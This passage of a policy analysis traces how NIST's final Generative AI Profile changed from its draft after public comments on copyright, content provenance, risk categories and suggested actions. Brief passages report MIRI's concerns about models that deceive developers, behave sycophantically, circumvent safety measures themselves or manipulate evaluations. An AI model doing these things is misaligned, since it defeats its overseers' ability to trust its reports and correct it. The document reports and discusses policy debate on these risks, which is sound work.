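| MG-3.1-007 | Scan outputs for plagiarised and protected material | Replace "plagiarized" with "copyright infringing" |

The change to MP-4.1-017 is based on the point that a licence does not determine whether a particular use is lawful. A licence may forbid the use a company has in mind, and works in the public domain need no licence. Garcia objected that MS-1.1-018 was impractical because deciding whether rights protect a single item can require detailed legal analysis, which nobody can do for every item in a huge dataset.

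The same objection applies to Garcia's own wording for MG-3.1-007, because a scan can't determine infringement, which is a legal conclusion. Hugging Face explained that software may detect word-for-word copying, but that judging whether an output is too similar to a protected work was an unsolved technical problem.

Garcia also asked NIST to confirm that a legal evaluation of fair use is an acceptable way to manage copyright risk, and to remove or revise a passage that could suggest a right to payment for the use of journalism. Garcia did not want NIST to encourage filters that block outputs merely for resembling an existing style, since these would restrict users more than the law does.

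The evidence that companies overreact to copyright came mostly from earlier internet disputes, such as abusive takedown notices and opportunistic lawsuits, and included no examples of AI companies discarding useful data. Hugging Face described how developers had often trained models on enormous collections of web material, including copyrighted books and code, which does not suggest excessive caution. Garcia's concern is more convincing for researchers and small organisations that can't afford a lawsuit.

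Hugging Face took a position between the two sides. It thought that the early stages of training should generally count as fair use, but that training on a narrow set of works to replace them in the market might not. It argued that a broad licensing requirement could push out smaller developers and earn creators very little. But it acknowledged that rights holders can't easily detect infringement or negotiate terms when they don't know what is in a dataset. It therefore supported the draft's action on training data transparency (GV-1.2-007) and wanted creators to have ways to keep their works out of that data.

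NIST's list of submissions also includes a joint one from three groups representing rights holders: the American Association of Independent Music, the National Music Publishers' Association and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). All three later signed RIAA's *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music, American Federation of Musicians* (2025), a March 2025 filing on the government's plans for AI. According to RIAA (2025), the signatories wanted AI companies to license training material on the free market and keep better records. They opposed new copyright exceptions like those that let developers in some countries copy works for data mining.

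That filing came nine months later and concerned a different policy, so it is only indirect evidence of what the associations wanted from the profile. Still, their position fits the draft's MP-4.1-017 and MS-1.1-018 much better than it fits Garcia's revisions, because publishers can't easily ask for a licence fee without records of the works in a dataset.

### Was content provenance ready?

SIIA had supported content provenance for years, but it thought NIST was recommending it too confidently. NIST's own draft on synthetic content, AI 100-4, described research gaps and a lack of international standards. SIIA asked NIST to make the profile's many provenance actions reflect that uncertainty, so that NIST would not endorse an imperfect method before better ones were available. SIIA expected these actions to be especially burdensome for small companies. M3AAWG doubted whether all the provenance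 record-keeping and reporting would be feasible.

Hugging Face, which hosts watermarking tools, said that a developer can build a watermark into the process that generates content, which gives strong protection but requires access to the model. Someone without that access can add a mark afterwards, but this may not work for text. Hugging Face considered watermarking potentially unreliable and "not yet tamperproof". EPIC similarly cautioned that limits make labels and watermarks less effective on their own.

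Garcia raised a different objection that better technology would not remove, which is that provenance data can include sensitive information about the person who made something. An anonymous critic of a government, for example, might not want a picture to carry a record of where it came from. Incomplete or wrong records could also lead to mistaken copyright claims, particularly if platforms act on them automatically. Garcia wanted organisations to weigh these risks to privacy and free expression before deciding whether to track content. Garcia also wanted NIST to point them to wider remedies for disinformation, such as reliable journalism, media literacy and content moderation.

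Improving provenance tools could make the privacy problem worse. In its comments on AI 100-4, BSA supported research into making metadata and watermarks harder to remove, which would help against a forger who strips the label from a fake video. But Garcia warned that tracking data that users can't see, or can't easily remove, puts their privacy at greater risk. Even if provenance tools had become reliable enough to satisfy SIIA, NIST would still have had to decide when people should be able to publish without them.

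## How did the final version differ from the draft?

NIST kept twelve risks and cut the suggested actions roughly in half. Hogan Lovells put the draft's total at more than 400. The final version has 212, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

NIST also broadened the profile's scope. The draft generally used "generative AI" to mean dual-use foundation models, while the final version used it to mean generative foundation models of any kind, with dual-use models as a subcategory. On the day it released the final version, NIST also released a separate draft, AI 800-1, on preventing the deliberate misuse of dual-use models, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

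### Which risks changed?

Four of the twelve risks got new names.

| Draft | Final version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Adds the ability to design weapons or dangerous agents |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Takes in hateful and stereotyping content |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Covers running models as well as training them |
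| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Loses hate speech and concentrates on discrimination, uneven performance and sameness |

The first new name is a compromise with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had suggested "CBRN Capabilities". The center also wanted the four hazards listed separately, but NIST did not do this. The center had considered "other dangerous biological materials" too broad, but the final wording, "other dangerous materials or agents", is even broader.

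NIST's view of the evidence was closer to Hugging Face's. It wrote that language models had given attack planners minimal help beyond what a search engine offers, and that making a weapon would still take expertise and materials. But it also recommended monitoring whether AI systems gain access to relevant data and tools, which was closer to the center's worry about automated laboratories. The center had named four CBRN actions and complained that they all dealt with training data. In the final version, about 30 actions carry the CBRN tag, including testing models before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.

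NIST moved hate speech out of the bias entry, which is close to what Murray and colleagues at GovAI had requested. Some overlap remains because the "hateful" entry now covers stereotyping content, while NIST still discusses stereotyped images under bias.

The environmental entry changed in the direction Hugging Face wanted. It now covers fine-tuning and everyday use, and one action (MS-2.12-003) calls for estimates of water as well as energy consumption. NIST agreed that there was no settled method for estimating these impacts. It did not extend the entry to chip factories.

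The biggest deletion was in the definition of Human-AI Configuration, a risk that kept its name. The draft's definition included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", as MIRI quoted it, along with deceptive behaviour by the system. MIRI wanted a separate category for misalignment and had proposed limiting this entry to aversion to algorithms, automation bias or over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. The final definition contains exactly those problems, but NIST did not create the new category, so the risk list no longer mentions misaligned goals.

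The word "misalignment" still appears in an appendix, where NIST wrote that acceptable use policies can reduce risks from "misalignment between systems and users". In context, this seems to mean a poor fit between a tool and the people using it. A little of the material on deception also remains under Confabulation, where NIST noted that a model may falsely claim to be human. That is a false output, which is very different from a model hiding its goals from its developers.

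### Why did NIST leave out future risks?

NIST limited the profile to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence and wrote that speculative risks from more advanced future systems "are not considered". This general restriction covered misalignment and ruled out most of what MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had asked for, as well as the loss-of-control entry that Murray and colleagues had proposed. NIST left room to add risks in later updates.

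The rule is defensible for a guide that companies are supposed to use immediately, but NIST applied it unevenly. The section on CBRN risks begins "In the future", and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities described there are beyond existing tools. Not all misalignment was speculative in 2024. MIRI's example, sycophancy, came from models already in use, but the final version also leaves it out.

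NIST mentioned two of the other additions that Murray and colleagues proposed, but did not put either on the risk list. These were effects on labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way. Both appear as examples of risks that extend beyond a single organisation, and monoculture also appears in an action on ranking risks (GV-1.3-005).

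### How did NIST reorganise the risks?

SIIA, a software trade association, wanted NIST to merge the list of risks into the AI RMF's trustworthy AI characteristics. NIST kept the list but ended each risk's description with the characteristics that the risk affects. The description of Data Privacy, for instance, lists "Accountable and Transparent", "Privacy Enhanced", "Safe" and "Secure and Resilient".

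The final version maps risks to characteristics, as SIIA did, but none of the eleven risks that SIIA mapped has the same set of characteristics in both. The final mapping is much closer to a table by Hall and Atherton (2024) in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, a collection of materials based on the draft. Six of the twelve risks have identical characteristics in the two documents, and the other six each differ by one characteristic. Patrick Hall also co-wrote the profile. Hall and Atherton offered their table as an example and noted that many other mappings were possible.

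NIST apparently rearranged this material late. In the introduction to the list, NIST directs readers to Section 3 and to tables in Appendix B for the mapping, but the mapping is in Section 2 and Appendix B contains the references.

Another passage is closer to SIIA's wording. NIST wrote that risks vary with a model's architecture, training mechanisms, types of data, level of access and context of use, and that organisations may tailor their measurements accordingly. But it did not adopt SIIA's further proposal to match actions to each kind of system, so a firm using a chatbot for internal memos still has to work out which of the 212 actions matter.

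Murray and colleagues had offered several ways of grouping the risks. In its fifth footnote, NIST suggested one possible grouping:

- **Technical or model risks:** confabulation, dangerous or hateful content, data privacy, the value chain, and bias.
- **Misuse by humans:** CBRN, data privacy, Human-AI Configuration, obscene content, information integrity and information security.
- **Ecosystem or societal risks:** data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property.

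NIST credited part of this scheme to the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim version came out in May 2024, after the draft. Unlike the grouping by contributor that Murray and colleagues proposed, the scheme has a category for failures of the model itself. It also puts Human-AI Configuration under misuse, which is odd because a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much is not misusing it as a forger does.

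### What happened to the suggested actions?

NIST dropped the "foundational" tag, which the draft had used to mark a supposed minimum set of actions. That set had over 315 actions, more than the entire final list. NIST now tells organisations that how they carry out the actions will depend on the risk, the system, its lifecycle stage and the people involved, as SIIA wanted. Murray and colleagues wanted a label for core actions to replace the tag, but NIST did not add one, so new users have a shorter list in no order of importance.

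Some tables of actions are much shorter in the final version. The draft had at least 17 actions under Map 4.1, which covers the technical and legal risks of components, and the final version has ten. Measure 1.1, which covers choosing how to measure risks, went from at least 18 actions to nine. NIST also renumbered the actions, so the same number can refer to different actions in the two versions, and readers have to compare the wording to see what happened to each one.

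| Draft action | Closest match in the final version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GV-4.3-003: "go/no-go" decisions before deployment | GV-1.3-002: minimum thresholds for approving deployment | Kept, under a different subcategory |
| MP-4.1-012: reproducibility, data sharing, version control and records | None; MS-2.8-003 mentions version control, and MS-2.9-002 covers model records | Removed as a single action |
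| MP-4.1-017: use licensed or open-source data and secure the right to proprietary data | MP-4.1-010: "appropriate diligence" on legal risks in training data | Rewritten |
| MS-1.1-018: track how many data items intellectual property rights cover | None | Removed |
| MG-3.1-007: scan outputs for plagiarised and protected material | MG-3.1-004: "reasonable measures" against outputs that reproduce training data | Softened and narrowed |
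| MS-2.6-010: check how the system handles malicious queries | MS-2.6-006 | Kept |

NIST removed MP-4.1-012 and no longer asks developers to share their training data, a request that had been SIIA's main objection to that action. It also removed the explicit support for reproducibility that Hugging Face had praised. NIST now tells organisations documenting where training data came from to balance transparency against "the proprietary nature of training approaches" (GV-1.2-001).

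NIST moved the "go/no-go" action to the subcategory on risk tolerance, which suits the thresholds that Murray and colleagues wanted to make more prominent. Two neighbouring actions also resemble their requests. One is a plan, drawn up before development begins, to test highly capable models for CBRN and hacking abilities (GV-1.3-003). The other is a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). NIST did not specify what level of risk is unacceptable, so the company still decides when to stop.

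The final version is also more cautious about disclosure. The draft's instruction, as Holistic AI quoted it, was to "Disclose use of GAI to end users". In the final version, NIST asks organisations to "consider" disclosure in relevant contexts (MP-5.1-003), so a company could follow the advice without ever telling users that it uses GAI. NIST asks them to weigh the purpose of disclosure, the audience, the risk and how often to repeat it.

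NIST did less about the complaint that readers couldn't tell which actions applied to them. The final version adds that actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, but it doesn't label each action by who should take it. It does link every action to at least one risk; the anti-abuse association M3AAWG had pointed out that some actions in the draft weren't linked to any. The "Unknowns" tag that Murray and colleagues noticed, which wasn't on the risk list, is gone, but one action (GV-1.4-002) is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which isn't on the list either.

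### Which of MIRI's actions does the final version resemble?

Although NIST rejected MIRI's new category, at least five final actions closely resemble ones that MIRI proposed:

- **MS-2.5-006:** regularly review safeguards, especially in "novel circumstances", and revisit the original reasons for thinking the system safe. This is MIRI's text almost word for word.
- **MP-4.1-008:** set up warnings for when a system is used in a new domain where earlier assumptions may fail. MIRI's example, a system that has gained new information or capabilities, is missing.
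- **MS-2.7-009:** check that security measures still work and that nobody has compromised them. MIRI had written "security and safety measures".
- **GV-1.7-001:** have protocols for deactivating systems when necessary. MIRI had added "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary".
- **MS-2.6-007:** evaluate the system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". MIRI wanted to evaluate the system's own ability to circumvent them.

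MIRI's version of the last action would have developers check whether the model could get around the controls by itself, but NIST changed this to checking whether users can trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The other four actions make sense for almost any software, and most of what NIST left out was specific to MIRI's concerns. The final version also has no equivalent of MIRI's safety case or its proposed tests for whether a system can manipulate evaluations.

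### What did NIST change on copyright?

In the final version, NIST defines the intellectual property risk as covering "alleged" copyrighted, trademarked or licensed content, possibly in situations outside fair use. Its longer description says the risk may arise where the use of a copyrighted work is not fair use. This is closer to the view of Garcia of Public Knowledge, who had stressed that using protected work without a licence can be lawful. Garcia had also asked NIST to confirm that a fair use evaluation is an acceptable way to manage the risk, but NIST did not. It also left out Garcia's warning that excessive caution could make models more biased. The description no longer mentions journalism, which was the subject of a passage Garcia wanted NIST to remove or revise.

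The final version matches one of Garcia's four proposed edits and resembles another. NIST removed MS-1.1-018, as Garcia had preferred. The rewritten MP-4.1-010 has companies examine whether their use of data is consistent with the law, which is similar to the legal review Garcia suggested, though it need not be independent. NIST did not make the other two edits. MS-2.8-001 still calls for statistics on infringement rather than "alleged" infringement, and the action on outputs still includes the word "plagiarized".

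That action now concerns outputs that reproduce particular training data, so it probably doesn't cover a picture that merely resembles an artist's style. Garcia would presumably have welcomed that change. But under another action, MS-2.6-002, organisations should assess the level of intellectual property infringement in their training data, and Garcia's objection to MS-1.1-018 applies here too.

### Did NIST change its advice on audits and provenance?

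SIIA had objected to third-party audits, and in the final tables NIST refers instead to independent or external "evaluations" and "assessments". The only action that still mentions auditing is about using real-time tools to trace AI-generated data. NIST says the evaluations should be proportional to the risks (GV-3.2-001), which partly meets SIIA's request for narrower recommendations. Despite the complaint from Murray and colleagues, NIST still groups external evaluations with "structured public feedback exercises" (GV-4.1-002).

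The final version has more on employees than the draft did. GV-2.1-005 calls for protecting whistleblowers who report lawbreaking, harm already done, or a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. Murray and colleagues had asked for whistleblower policies, but the standard of evidence for reporting a risk is hard to meet for an employee who has seen only early warning signs.

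NIST acknowledged that no formal channels existed for reporting incidents. It pointed organisations to public databases, including the one for common software vulnerabilities that Hugging Face had used as a model. It did not propose running its own central system for AI flaws.

Content provenance remained prominent in the final version, where about one in six actions mentions it by name. Several actions now reflect doubts about the technology. NIST asks organisations to measure how reliable watermarks and similar methods are, including how often they give false results (MS-2.7-005), and to judge how well they address particular harms (MP-5.1-002). Hugging Face had warned that watermarking was not yet tamperproof, but MS-2.8-003 recommends a "tamper-proof history" of each time someone generates, modifies or shares content. NIST also finished the profile before its own guide to these methods,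 AI 100-4, which it listed as "to be published".

The final version partly addresses Garcia's concern about privacy. Two actions deal with how provenance data affects privacy and with the risk of linking AI-generated content to individuals (MS-2.2-002 and MS-2.2-004). But the appendix on governance lists "Discouraging anonymous use" among the measures available to organisations, with no exception for people who need anonymity.

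### Did NIST explain its changes?

The final version contains no response to the comments and no table of accepted and rejected suggestions, and NIST does not appear to have published either one separately. NIST's July announcement does not explain the changes either. In one footnote in the final version, NIST mentions, without naming them, that "some commenters" objected to the word "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to AI.

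NIST had little time to write a detailed reply. It published the final version 54 days after the comment deadline, and its editorial board had approved the text only the day before.

NIST credits its public working group and several requests for information, along with the comments on the draft, as influences on the final version. It says the actions mainly address the working group's four priorities, and that it may later add AI RMF subcategories outside those priorities. NIST also postponed the glossary, which it planned to develop and publish online, so the final version had no place for the definitions MIRI had proposed for "misalignment" and "agentic AI systems".

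### Where does the profile stand now?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this did not withdraw the profile. NIST still listed it in December 2025, with its original date of July 26, 2024.

NIST's revision of the AI RMF under the White House AI Action Plan poses a more direct problem. Three of the profile's risks are close to the subjects that NIST has to take out of the AI RMF:

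- **Information Integrity** is the most exposed, because misinformation is part of its definition.
- **Harmful Bias or Homogenization** covers discrimination and worse performance for some groups. How much of it would have to change depends on how broadly NIST reads "diversity, equity and inclusion".
- **Environmental Impacts** is about energy use, carbon emissions and ecosystems, although its description does not mention climate change by name.

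Even if NIST doesn't change these entries, changes to the AI RMF could make the profile outdated, because each action table begins with a subcategory copied from the framework. For example, Map 1.2 calls for teams that reflect "demographic diversity". If NIST removes that phrase from the AI RMF, the profile's copy will no longer match the original.

NIST left misaligned objectives out of the risk list but later named them as a concern in a request for information on the security of AI agents.
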